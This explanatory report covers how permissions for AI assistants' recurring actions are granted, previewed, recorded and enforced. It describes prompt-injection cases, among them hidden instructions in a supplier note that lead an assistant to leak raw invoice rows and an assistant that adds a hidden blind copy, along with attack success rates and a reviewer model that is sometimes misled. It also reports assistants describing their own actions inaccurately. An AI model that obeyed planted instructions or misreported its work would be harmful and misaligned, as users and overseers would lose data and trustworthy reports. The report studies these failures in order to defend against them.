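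Whether a service can cut off an access token immediately depends on the token's design. Some tokens are only references, so the mail service has to look up what each one allows on the authorization server, the system that issues tokens. Once the user revokes access, the next request fails. Other tokens contain all the details, so the mail service can check them faster, without contacting the authorization server. However, it can't detect that the user has revoked access unless the two systems have a separate link, and even then the change may reach some servers before others.

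Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest short-lived access tokens as an alternative. If the user revokes access at 15:50, a one-hour token issued at 15:30 still works at 16:00, but a five-minute token expires by 15:55. In *Token Lifetimes and Security in OAuth 2.0*, Flanagan ranks real-time revocation as more secure, but says many organizations aren't ready for it and should consider short-lived tokens. Under the standard, if the server responds to a revocation request that it is unavailable, the app must assume the token still exists and may try again later. An assistant that shows "access removed" before the server confirms it would mislead the user.

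Short-lived tokens don't stop an email that the mail service has already accepted for later delivery, because the service no longer needs the token to send it. The user, or a program acting for them, has to cancel the queued email separately. Scheduled tasks in the assistant may also have to be stopped separately, as Tom's Guide warned about OpenAI's dots. A single "stop" button would have to cancel the schedule, cancel the queued emails and revoke the tokens, in that order, because the program may need a valid token to cancel a queued email.

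Thinklio's design keeps all tokens and passwords in one store, which makes the external calls on the agents' behalf. When someone revokes a credential there, every agent that depends on it loses access immediately. A broader proposal, the IETF's *Global Token Revocation* (2026), would let a single request revoke all of a user's tokens. That would suit a stolen account, but it would revoke too much if the user only wanted to stop one weekly email.

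### Permissions that expire on phones

Phones and browsers have tried temporary permissions on a large scale. Apple added an "Allow Once" button for location in iOS 13, according to How-To Geek, and Android 11 followed with "Only this time" for location, microphone and camera. According to Android Developers' *Request runtime permissions*, the Android permission lasts while the app is visible and for a short time after the user leaves, or longer if the app started a visible background service before then.

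Chrome's version has more exact limits. As Chrome for Developers' *One-time permissions in Chrome* explains, the permission ends when the user closes or leaves the page, when the user revokes it, after 16 hours, or after five minutes in the background. The five-minute clock doesn't start while a page is still using the camera or microphone. In Firefox and Safari, one-time access to the camera and microphone is the default, according to Bruaroey (2025), in *One-time permissions are here to stay!*

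These rules all treat the user's presence as a sign of consent, which makes sense for a video call. But the Friday summary has to go out even if the user is away, and a permission that ended five minutes after the user left could expire before then.

Android's automatic reset comes closer to what an assistant needs. If the user doesn't open an app for a few months (at least three, according to 9to5Google), Android removes the app's sensitive permissions. The feature began with Android 11, and Visontay and Jiang (2021), in *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices*, announced its extension to phones running Android 6 and later. They also note that some company-managed apps are exempt and that apps that work mainly in the background can ask the user to turn the reset off. An always-on assistant would likely make that request.

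There is little evidence on how these features change which permissions people leave in place. Chrome's developers suggest that "Allow this time" may make people more willing to try a feature and less willing to grant permanent access, but they give no figures. Visontay and Jiang don't report how many permissions the reset removed or how many users restored them. In *Approximate vs Precise*, Berke and Johnson (2026) recorded the hypothetical choices of 2,579 Android users shown permission dialogs with an "Only this time" button. Their results combine that option with "While using the app", so the share who chose it is unknown.

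An older field study, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), better measures how well a lasting permission matches what people want. It examined Android's practice of asking the first time an app requests a permission and reusing the answer. The reused answer went against the user's wishes about one time in seven. The study attributes this to context, since users consider more than which app is asking for which permission. Regular renewal would therefore fix only part of the problem. A user may be happy with the summary on most Fridays but object to it in the week of the dispute, and a renewal on the first of the month wouldn't catch that.

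### The cost of short permissions

Shorter permissions mean more requests. If a set-up fault makes every weekly summary wrong and the user always spots it at renewal, a twelve-week permission allows twelve bad emails, a four-week permission allows four, and a one-week permission allows one. Over twelve weeks, asking three times instead of once prevents eight bad emails, while asking twelve times instead of three prevents only three more.

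The gain shrinks further if people look less carefully when requests are frequent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user spots the fault 80% of the time at a four-weekly renewal but only 20% at a weekly one. The expected number of bad emails is then about 5.0 with four-weekly renewals and 4.7 with weekly ones, so nine extra decisions make almost no difference. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns of a worse outcome, in which people tired of requests choose a broad "remember my approval" option and end up with less protection than under a longer bounded permission.

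A system can avoid this by renewing permissions without asking the user. In the five-plane architecture, a controlling program reissues short permissions at intervals and logs each renewal. This limits how long a stolen permission works, but it doesn't confirm that the user still wants the summary. The program could therefore renew access every hour while the user renews the task every month.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would limit default standing permissions to routine, low-stakes tasks with easily reversible results, and adapt permissions for other tasks to their risk. The Friday summary is low-stakes in most weeks, but nobody can reliably take back an email once Daniel has read it. Monthly renewal seems a reasonable compromise for the summary, while a task that only files the user's own notes could run for a year at a time.

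Watson suggests that an app whose access is about to expire ask the user to renew it the next time they are present, or contact them separately, so that a background task doesn't stop without warning. He also proposes a page where the user can extend a permission before it runs out. For example, the user could renew permission for Friday's summary on Tuesday.

A renewal request would be more useful if it showed what the assistant had done since the last one. For the Friday summary, it might list four emails to Daniel Ortiz, one retry, one blocked attempt to copy in an outside address, and the new end date. The blocked attempt would alert the user to the subcontractor's comment in the tracker. Thinklio's audit log already records most of the necessary details, including the time, type and outcome of each action, and users can see their own entries. The program should build the list from that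 log, because a model that has followed a hidden instruction may also describe its work incorrectly.

This kind of renewal is still mostly a design idea, and it is unclear whether people would read the list any more closely than other requests. For privacy, Thinklio's log also stores a summary of each message instead of the full text, so an email containing a paragraph about the dispute could be listed as "weekly project status, sent". The user would have to open the emails to find the paragraph.

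## Previews and what an approval covers

A preview is what the user sees of an action before it happens. When the user grants the permission in December, a preview can cover at most the first of the twelve Friday emails, because nobody has written the others yet. Designers can handle the other eleven in several ways, which differ mainly in what the user has agreed to by the end.

### Approving emails that nobody has written

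The strictest option is for the user to approve the exact text every time. Each Friday the assistant shows the finished email and waits for a yes. The user approves each of the twelve emails separately, so the assistant has standing permission to write them but needs a new approval to send each one. This fails if the user can't be reached or says yes without reading.

A draft-only permission has much the same effect. The assistant may save drafts in the mailbox, but only the user can send them. The user sees the actual recipients and text in an ordinary mail program and can edit the email before sending it. Drafts can go out of date, though. If the user sends Friday's draft on Tuesday, Daniel Ortiz gets figures that are four days old.

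Nylas treats drafting as a two-week trial and advises against letting the assistant send alone if it would have sent even one wrong message in that time. After the trial, Nylas recommends comparing at least 100 messages with what a person would have approved. At one email a week, this would take almost two years, but a smaller sample is much weaker evidence. At 95% confidence, an assistant that makes no errors in n messages could still have a true error rate of up to 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3% after 100 messages and 22% after twelve.

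With a fixed template, the user approves the wording once, and only named fields may vary, each within an approved range. For example: "The team finished [number] tasks this week and [number] remain. The next milestone is [name], due on [date]." In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built a gateway, a program that sits between an assistant and the services it uses, with an "allow similar" box that works in much the same way. Ticking it fixes every detail of the approved action except a few fields, which may vary within limits such as a maximum amount or text length. Recipients, accounts, file locations and web addresses never vary. This permission lasts for only one session with the assistant, so the Friday summary would need a longer-lived one.

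A template fails if its correct sentences are filled in with wrong numbers. Templates also tend to grow. The user will eventually want a "comments" field, where the assistant can write about the dispute with Daniel's firm. Kodathala and colleagues proved that their permissions stay within the limits the user approved, but the proof doesn't cover free text.

The user could instead approve the first email as a sample and let a program send later ones that are similar enough, but then the user doesn't decide what counts as similar. Comparing wording is unreliable, because adding "Our margin on this phase is 31%" to a 200-word summary changes under 4% of the words, while an honest report on a week when three milestones slipped might change half of them. A language model could compare meaning instead, but it can misjudge too. The sample may also be unusual, for example if it covers the first week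 after the holidays, when there is little to report.

Another option is a delay in which the user can object. The assistant shows the email at 14:00 and sends it at 16:00 unless the user stops it. The user has agreed that silence means yes. The rule in UT Austin's lecture on approvals, *Authorization you build*, is never to treat an unavailable person as having given permission. The program can't distinguish a user who read the email and was happy with it from one whose phone was off. Waiting for proof that the user had opened the preview would help, but the summary would again depend on the user being available.

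Finally, the assistant can act first and let the user review and undo the action later. Here the user has agreed to clean up after mistakes. This works for a file in the user's own folder, but not for an email that Daniel has read. Mail programs that offer to undo a send hold the message back for a few seconds, which is a very short objection delay. For email, a later review mostly helps prevent mistakes in the following week's message.

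The table compares how these approaches handle a Friday when the user is on a plane, a Friday when the tracker contains a note about the dispute, and a set-up fault that makes the assistant read the wrong project's tracker from the start.

| | User on a plane | Note about the dispute | Wrong tracker from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text each time, or drafts only | No email | User can remove it | User can catch it on 8 January |
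| Template | Email goes out | Has no field to go in | Wrong figures every week |
| Sample, then similarity | Email goes out | Depends on the judge | User can catch it on 8 January, but later emails will resemble a bad sample |
| Objection delay | Email goes out unread | User can object in time | User can catch it on 8 January |
| Review afterwards | Email goes out | Daniel has already read it | At least one bad email |

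### What a preview should show

All of these approaches except the bare template depend on the user seeing what the assistant will do or has done. "Send weekly summary to Daniel?" does not give them enough information. An adequate preview of the Friday email would include the following.

| Part of the preview | For the Friday summary | Mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Every full address, including copies and the members of any list | The email is going to Daniel Okoro |
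| Sender | The user's work address | The assistant is using the shared team mailbox |
| Text | The whole email, with any earlier messages below it | A paragraph concerns another client |
| Attachments | The file itself and the sources the assistant used for it | The file contains the budget |
| Links | The full address and who can open the page | People outside the project have access |
| Later effects | Delivery time, repeats and any new access for others | The email will go out after 31 March |

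The sources of an attachment matter because an action can be wrong even when every visible detail looks fine. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an assistant to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the assistant to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The assistant then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks harmless.

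The proposed remedy is a preview that repeats the user's original restriction word for word, lists the exact action, and describes the combined effect in a sentence or two, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user can open the log entries behind each claim. A recorder separate from the assistant tracks which files the assistant read before it wrote a new one, and the new file inherits the history of all of them. This is deliberately cautious, so if the assistant opened the budget while writing the Friday summary, the summary would count as coming from the budget even if it contained no budget figures.

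The preview is only as reliable as that record. In a test on 120 scripted violations, the recorder and its checks flagged 107, reported missing evidence for six and missed seven, so a user who relied on the preview would have had no warning of those seven.

### Why the assistant's own summary is weak evidence

The easiest preview to build is one the assistant writes itself, but the user may then approve a description that doesn't match what the mail service receives. If the assistant has confused the two Daniels, it will probably describe the email as going to the right one. If it has followed a hidden instruction, that instruction can also shape the description.

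Kodathala and colleagues describe an assistant that emails a report to the user's boss and adds a blind copy to an outside address. The assistant's description of the email was accurate except that it left out the copy. They showed it to 15 language models acting as automatic approvers, and all 15 approved. When the gateway instead built the preview from the actual email, all 15 refused. They didn't test people. A person in a hurry might well miss the extra address even in the gateway's preview, but nobody could have found it in the assistant's description.

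The labels on a web page are unreliable because whoever controls the page can write anything on a button. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a preview built from what the browser is about to submit, including the real destination, recipient, amount and file. It also shows whether each detail came from the user's instructions or from the page. The preview appears in the browser's own frame, which the page can't alter.

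An assistant's account of its actions can mislead the user even when nobody is attacking the system. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of a browser-using assistant. In one, a participant ordering a pizza read the log and believed its report that three items had been added to the cart, but the cart contained only two.

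The assistant's explanation can still tell the user why the email is going out. Kodathala and colleagues keep it in the preview, collapsed and labelled as untrusted.

### Whether people notice errors

A complete and accurate preview helps only if people notice when the proposed action is wrong. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer approved or refused twelve actions that an assistant proposed, six of which broke the user's instructions. The actions involved email and calendars, shared documents or purchasing. The researchers divided the volunteers equally among four versions of the approval screen.

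| Approval screen | Bad actions approved | Good actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

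People who saw the short description approved more than half of the bad actions. More information clearly helped, but people still approved about a quarter of them on the best screen. The benefit of organizing the facts around the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, the approval rate for bad actions was 7.9 percentage points lower on that screen than with the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When spotting the problem required connecting several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 bad actions on each of these two screens.

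Half of the actions in the study were bad, a much higher share than in a working mailbox. If users refused good and bad emails at the same rates when only one email in 100 was bad, they would refuse about 18 good emails for every bad one caught, with either the short description or the best screen. The rates probably wouldn't hold, because people get used to saying yes. Hossain and colleagues expect this habit to be the main risk when violations are rare.

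Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied how people check an assistant's finished work, with twelve participants in each study. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though the participants could follow each step the assistant took. The researchers then designed a clearer display, and people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely improved. Those who missed an error with the new display were also more confident that the assistant was right than those who missed one with the old display. The difference was large, at 0.85 standard deviations, but with so few people it is a rough estimate.

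Attacks are even harder to notice. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people carried out whole tasks with assistants, and only 8.6% noticed when a compromised assistant deceived them.

Reviewers may do better when they already know the subject. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician usually knows what the patient said, much as the user knows the project. The paper also reports that omissions can be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. In the Friday summary, the user would probably notice a false claim about a milestone sooner than a missing sentence about a delay.

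### When the action changes after the approval

However carefully a user reads an email preview, they approve the email only as it was at the time. Suppose the user approves a summary at noon and the assistant emails it at 16:00. Before then, the assistant could rewrite the text with new figures, the client could add someone to a mailing list, or a colleague could save a new version of the attached file. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use.

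Kodathala and colleagues looked for this gap in toolkits for building assistants and could measure it in eight cases. In four, the action could be changed after a person had approved it, for instance by altering the saved state of the paused task. In three, the toolkit carried out exactly what the person had approved. The remaining one withstood some changes but not others.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) describes one response, which is to rewrite the user's request before the assistant sees it, adding an instruction to check the current state again just before acting. This may reduce mistakes, but it relies on the model following the instruction. A stronger safeguard is to tie the approval to a hash of the exact action, much as European payment rules tie approval to the amount and payee. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from the data, and changing even one comma changes it. The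 program continues only if the hash of the action about to happen matches the hash of the action the user approved.

For the Friday summary, it would work like this:

1. The program puts together the finished email: sender, every address, subject, text, contents of attached files and delivery time. It uses a standard form, so that "Daniel.Ortiz" and "daniel.ortiz" at the same company count as one address.
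2. It stores this version and calculates its hash.
3. It builds the preview from the stored version, and the user approves it.
4. It records the approval with the hash, the user's identity, an expiry time and a code that works only once.
5. At 16:00 it calculates the hash again for the email it is about to send and compares the two. It also checks facts outside the email, such as who is on a mailing list and whether the project is still open.
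6. If everything matches, it sends the email, marks the approval as used and records what the mail service did. If anything differs, it stops, tells the user what changed and asks for approval of the new version.

As with retries, the program should send the stored email, because a reworded one would need a new approval. The expiry also has to fit the job. UT Austin's example lasts 15 minutes, which would be too short for an email approved at noon, but an expiry of 17:00 the same day would work.

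If the email contains a link, the hash covers the web address but not the page behind it, so a colleague could add the budget to the status page at 15:00 and the check would still pass. To prevent this, the program would have to link to a fixed copy or include the page's version in the hash.

The approval must also come from the user. Biometric Update notes that the record means nothing if the assistant can click its own approve button, and suggests a passkey tap or biometric check for riskier requests. Kodathala and colleagues have the user's phone sign the hash with a passkey, a credential stored on the device. The passkey doesn't display what it signs, so the user must still trust the page that shows the preview. In their simulations, the phone gave no measurable extra protection over a trusted confirmation on the computer where the assistant runs.

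### One effect in one state

UT Austin's lecture limits an approval to "one exact effect to one exact state, never a goal". Its example of a goal is an instruction to fix grades and notify everyone, which leaves the assistant to work out which grades to change and whom to tell while it is already acting. "Keep Daniel informed" is also a goal, because the assistant could write to him daily, or give him access to the tracker, and reasonably claim to be doing what the user asked. "Send this email to Daniel Ortiz at 16:00 today", by contrast, specifies an exact effect.

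The state is harder to check, because a program can recheck only the conditions that somebody thought to list. Suppose the summary ends "We look forward to starting the next phase", and at 15:00, after the user has approved it, Daniel's firm announces that it won't pay the last invoice. The email, the recipient and the attachment are unchanged, so the hashes match, but the user approved that sentence before the announcement.

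There is some evidence that people can ask for an email without meaning to approve whatever the assistant writes. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students did five everyday tasks with an AI agent, one of which was to draft and send an email to a professor. The agent sent the email without showing it to them first. All 20 students raised this as a concern and 18 wanted a preview, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. On a five-point scale, their wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for any other task. One student acknowledged having told the agent to send the email and still expected a chance to review it. But this was the students' first use of the agent, and they were writing to someone whose opinion mattered, so they might care less about previewing the twelfth in a series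 of status reports.

Applied strictly, the principle rules out any standing permission to send messages, because a standing permission covers emails before their final versions exist. This seems too strict for routine messages. Hossain and colleagues measured 33 seconds per approval with their best screen. At that rate, approving twelve Friday summaries would take less than seven minutes, but approving 40 appointment confirmations a day would take about 22 minutes daily, and the user would soon stop reading them. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), one participant faced with checking every step said "I'd rather do it myself", and participants accepted fewer checks when the assistant was accurate.

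A UT Austin lecture puts email among the actions that need exact human approval, whatever the email contains. But it also says that the level of control should match the impact of an action, and by that standard an appointment confirmation needs less control than a message that accepts a contract. Nylas similarly considers routine status replies suitable for automatic sending, but keeps a person involved for anything that commits the company to money, contracts or legal positions.

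A more workable test is whether the user could have foreseen every message the permission allows. The four-field template passes because the user can picture any email it could produce, including one with bad figures. A permission to send "something like the first one" fails, and so does a template with an open comments field.

For the Friday summary, the user could therefore approve the template, check that the figures in the first completed email on 8 January come from the right tracker, and have the assistant save anything else as a draft. In the week of the dispute, Daniel would get the usual figures at 16:00, and the rest would wait until the user decided what to tell him.

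## Recording a permission and checking each action against it

Once the user has chosen a recipient, a channel, a time window and a template, the program needs those limits in a form it can read. The permission record is the stored, machine-readable statement of what the user allowed. For the Friday summary, it might look like this:

```
id:           friday-summary-1
granted by:   the user, 18 December 2026, 10:12
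granted to:   the assistant, for this task only
may read:     the project tracker
action:       send email
channel:      work mailbox, from user@work.example
recipients:   daniel.ortiz@client.example
dates:        8 January 2027 to 31 March 2027
hours:        Fridays, 16:00 to 17:00, London time
uses:         12, at least 6 days apart
subject:      "Weekly project status"
text:         "The team finished [a] tasks this week and [b] remain.
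              The next milestone is [c], due on [d]."
fields:       a, b: whole numbers from 0 to 200
              c, d: a milestone in the tracker and its due date
attachments:  none
status:       active
```

The record leaves out anything that changes from week to week. A separate log lists which emails have gone out and when, so the record changes only when the user changes it. The words "for this task only" stop another job, such as one that sorts the user's inbox, from using the permission. The record also fixes the subject line, because otherwise the assistant could put the project's price there.

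### The decision rule

The enforcement point is the part of the system that checks a proposed action against the record and can stop it. It needs four facts about the action: the set R of everyone who would receive the message, the channel c (app, account, sender and type of action), the delivery time t and the finished message x. The record supplies the allowed recipients A, the channel C, the time window W (including the six-day gap), the maximum number of uses N and the set T of messages that the template can produce. The log supplies n, the number of different emails the program has already sent under this permission. The program allows the action only if

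R ≠ ∅ and R ⊆ A and c = C and t ∈ W and n < N and x ∈ T and the permission is active.

The program must know who will receive the message, and every recipient must be on the list. The channel must match, the time must fall inside the window, at least one use must remain, the content must fit the approved form, and the user must not have revoked the permission. If any condition fails, the message does not go out.

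When a condition fails, the program either asks the user or blocks the action. Asking is risky because anyone who can hide an instruction in the tracker can trigger a question, and the user may approve a bad action. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers approved about a quarter of the bad actions even on the best approval screen. A sensible rule is to block the action when the recipient or channel is wrong, since a thief needs to change one of those, and to ask when only the time or content is wrong.

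The table applies the rule to six proposed actions. In each case the permission is active and no earlier summary has gone out, except for the retry.

| Proposed action | Recipients | Channel | Time | Uses | Content | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template email to Daniel Ortiz, Friday 8 January, 16:00 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Send |
| The same email with the subcontractor copied in | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Block |
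| The same text by SMS to Ortiz's phone | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Block |
| The same email on Saturday 9 January, 10:00 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Ask |
| A retry at 16:04 on Friday, after the connection timed out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Send the stored email again |
| The same email with "Phase two will cost £48,000" added | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Save as a draft and ask |

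The SMS fails the recipient check as well as the channel check, because the record lists an email address, not a phone number. If the record listed Daniel Ortiz himself instead of an address, only the channel check would stop the message. If the user approves the Saturday email, the approval covers only that email and doesn't change the record.

The retry passes only because the program recognizes its idempotency key. Without the key, the six-day gap would block it, even if Ortiz had never received the first attempt. On 26 March the count would block it too, because the first attempt had already counted as the twelfth use.

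Counting can also go wrong if two copies of the program run at once. Both might read n = 11, calculate that one use remains, and each send an email. The program should reserve the use before it sends anything, in a single step that a second copy cannot interrupt.

### When rules overlap or conflict

A user will soon have more than one permission, and each action must meet every condition of a single record. Suppose the assistant may send the Friday template to Daniel Ortiz and may also send purchase-order reminders, which contain prices, to the user's accountant. The program must reject an email to Ortiz that contains a price, because the recipient matches one record and the content matches the other.

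OAuth's extension for detailed requests works the same way. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, specifies that a request object covers every combination of the values it lists. An app that lists "read" and "write" alongside "contacts" and "photos" gets all four combinations. If it only needs to read contacts and write photos, it has to send two objects. Likewise, if a user wants to allow a different kind of content for each of two recipients, a single record listing both recipients and both kinds of content would allow four pairings instead of two.

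Permissions can also conflict with bans. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that checks each of an assistant's tool calls, such as "send email", against a list of rules. The system applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, so a ban has no exceptions, as in Claude Code. It also blocks any call that matches no rule. A user who wants no email to go out except the Friday summary should therefore allow the summary and write no ban on email, because the system already blocks any email that no rule allows. Explicit bans suit actions that no later permission should allow, such as emailing Daniel Okoro before the price negotiation.

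An employer may also have rules. Thinklio sets permissions for the organization, the team and the user, and each lower level can only match or tighten the level above. If the company prohibits sending without approval, the user's Friday permission only lets the assistant prepare the email and ask. Progent also lets several parties stack their rules, but the highest-ranking rule that explicitly allows or forbids a call decides. A company rule that allowed all email to the client's domain would therefore override the user's own ban on emailing Okoro. Thinklio's approach is safer for an assistant that acts for one person, because one party's permission can't cancel another's ban. However, Thinklio's specification includes lists of allowed and blocked recipients but doesn't define what happens to an address on both.

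Rules can also conflict because the user changes their mind. If the user tells the assistant in February to send Daniel's firm nothing until they have spoken, the program should suspend the permission immediately, without a confirmation screen. If it has misunderstood, the result is a late summary. The program should be more careful with a spoken request to widen the permission.

### From "keep Daniel posted" to a record

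A user's request to "keep Daniel posted" calls for repeated updates to someone called Daniel, but it doesn't specify which Daniel, which account to send from, how often to update him, when to stop, or what he may be told.

Biometric Update describes a similar request in which an invented employee, Emily, asks a workplace assistant to get her view access to a dashboard. The workflow takes her identity from her sign-in and searches a catalog of dashboards she is allowed to discover. If two match, it asks her to choose, and from then on it uses the system's identifier, which stays accurate if someone renames the dashboard. The assistant then shows her exactly what it will submit. When she confirms, the workflow records the assistant, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for view access. A different dashboard or a higher access level needs a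 new confirmation.

"Keep Daniel posted" needs a few more steps because it recurs:

1. A model turns the sentence into a draft record and marks the gaps.
2. The program looks up "Daniel", finds two contacts and asks the user which one.
3. The program fills the other gaps with narrow defaults, such as one email a week for three months.
4. The program, not the model, turns the finished record back into plain words: "Every Friday between 16:00 and 17:00 until 31 March, the assistant may send this text from your work address to daniel.ortiz@client.example, at most 12 times."
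5. The user confirms. The program stores the record, the original request and the sentence it displayed.

The user has to confirm the permission because only they know what they meant. An employer can limit what the user may delegate but can't say whether "posted" meant weekly. The program, rather than the model, produces both the confirmation sentence and the previews because the model would probably repeat any misreading.

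If a permission is recorded too narrowly, the assistant keeps asking or leaves drafts, and the user notices within a week or two, but one recorded too widely looks normal until the assistant sends an email it shouldn't have. The confirmation should therefore make clear how much the permission allows, for example by stating that a rule for the client's domain would let the assistant write to 38 people.

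Researchers disagree about how much of this work users should do. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 systems that let individual users set limits for AI agents. In six, users can write their rules in ordinary language. One of these is IronCurtain, an open-source assistant that uses a model to turn the user's words into rules. Another five predict the limits from the request and its context without asking the user, which saves effort but means that nobody has confirmed that the limits are right.

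### The assistant's own instructions

The assistant can check each action itself by following its instructions, or a second model or fixed code outside any model can do the check. According to Biometric Update, proposed design tenets from NIST, the US standards agency, recommend separating the component that decides what to attempt from the one that decides what is allowed.

| | Assistant's instructions | Second model | Fixed code |
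|---|---|---|---|
| What applies the limit | The model that proposes the action | Another model | A program that reads the record |
| Can a hidden comment in the tracker change the decision? | Yes | Possibly, if the model reads the comment | No |
| Same decision every time? | No | No | Yes, for the same action, record and log |
| Can it judge free text? | Yes | Yes | Only its form |

Putting the limit in the model's instructions is the easiest option to set up, and it covers every channel, including a browser. But it doesn't separate the check from the model, so a model that has followed a hidden instruction is still the one applying the limit.

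Some models resist hidden instructions much better than others. Shi and colleagues tested several on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material the assistant reads. Without added defenses, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against GPT-4o, 6.8% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.8% against a Meta model trained to resist such attacks. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But 6.8% is about one attack in 15, and someone who can comment in the tracker can try again every week.

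### A second model as reviewer

OpenAI added a reviewing model to Codex, its coding assistant, in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and by default has to ask the user before acting outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that users found these requests so tiresome that some switched the limits off and others wrote very broad rules. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a programmer might run.

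With Auto-review, a separate model approves or denies each request to leave the sandbox, based on what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely harm. OpenAI keeps the reviewer separate because the main model is working to finish the task and may treat an approval as an obstacle. The reviewer explains each denial, and Codex then finds an acceptable alternative in more than half of cases. After repeated denials, the system stops the session.

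OpenAI illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After the denials, Codex found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times, so the user would have faced three questions instead of 720. OpenAI calls the snapshot "illustrative" and notes that the ratios depend on the use, the environment and the sandbox settings. It doesn't report how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

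Its tests on artificial cases give a better idea of the errors. The reviewer caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. It caught 90.2% when deletions and data tampering were included, although OpenAI argues that most of the missed cases weren't serious. It also caught 90.3% of the cases in which an overeager assistant went too far with no attacker involved. These cases are the closest to what a user with a standing permission would worry about, but they concerned coding work, so the rate for emails could be higher or lower.

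Trębacz and colleagues report that, in tests, people and other AI systems misled the reviewer into approving commands it shouldn't have. OpenAI doesn't expect this kind of system ever to give firm guarantees. The reviewer also checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so it can miss a model that hides its purpose behind an innocent-looking request.

### Fixed code

Fixed code compares the action with the record, so a persuasive tracker comment can't change the result. Shi and colleagues measured the effect of adding one such system, Progent. Its rules cover a tool's name and the values the assistant passes to it, so one rule could allow "send email" only if the recipient is daniel.ortiz@client.example. When Progent blocks a call, it returns the reason to the model and suggests trying another tool. This would be risky if some tools went unchecked, but Progent blocks any tool without a matching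 rule.

In Shi and colleagues' system, a model rather than the user writes these rules. It drafts them from the user's request before the assistant reads anything else, so an attacker's text can't influence the first draft. The model proposes changes as the assistant learns more, and by then it may have read an attacker's text. A solver, a separate program that can prove or disprove logical statements, therefore compares the old and new rules. The new rules take effect automatically only if they allow no calls that the old rules blocked. Any other change needs approval.

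For the Friday summary, moving the end date from 31 March to 26 February would narrow the permission, and replacing Ortiz's address with the client's domain would widen it. Moving the email to Thursdays would also need approval, even though the assistant would send no more emails, because the current permission doesn't cover Thursdays.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On ASB, a benchmark with ten other kinds of assistant, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The assistants remained about as good at their tasks. In both tests, Progent automatically approved every proposed change to the rules, to imitate a careless user. With the first draft of the rules and no changes, the AgentDojo rate was 2.5%, so most of the protection came from limits set at the start. When a person reviewed the rules and removed the inappropriate ones, no attack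 succeeded. Only 6% of the changes widened the rules and would have needed someone's attention.

These results support using fixed code for the recipient and the channel, but they don't cover everything in the Friday record. Progent's rules can refer only to the values in a call, so they can't check the time or count uses. A developer would have to add the Friday window and the twelve-use limit separately. Progent also can't check an assistant that works by clicking on a screen, and it can't stop harm that its rules allow, such as a budget figure in an email to Ortiz.

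*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes three criticisms of Progent: people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, the rules cover tool calls but not the text the assistant produces, and a malicious document could cause an update that loosens the rules. The solver resolves the third criticism if somebody reviews the changes that loosen the rules, but not if those changes are approved automatically.

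### Research systems and products

Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in the 21 systems they surveyed: little effort for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement that gives the same answer every time. Twelve systems aimed to save effort, eleven had formal rules and twelve had predictable enforcement, but none fully achieved all three. For a personal assistant, it may matter more that only six of the systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it, and two of those allow changes only between sessions. A user who learned of the dispute with Daniel's firm during a long session might have no way to stop the summary.

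Their survey covers work up to early June 2026, and one of the two researchers did most of the sorting. It classifies an August 2025 version of Progent, listed under a different title, as a system whose users write the rules themselves. The version in which a model drafts the rules and a solver checks them seems closer to achieving all three.

Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial products in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's assistant for desktop work), Codex, and ChatGPT in both its ordinary chat mode and its agent mode, which controls a remote browser. They gave each product access to a test mailbox or folder where it allowed this, tried every setting, then revoked the access and checked whether it had ended. Most products relied on asking the user questions frequently. The usual alternative was review by a model, over which the user had little or no control.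 Codex had a switch for its reviewer, but it applied to every tool in the session, so a user couldn't turn on review for files and keep manual approval for email.

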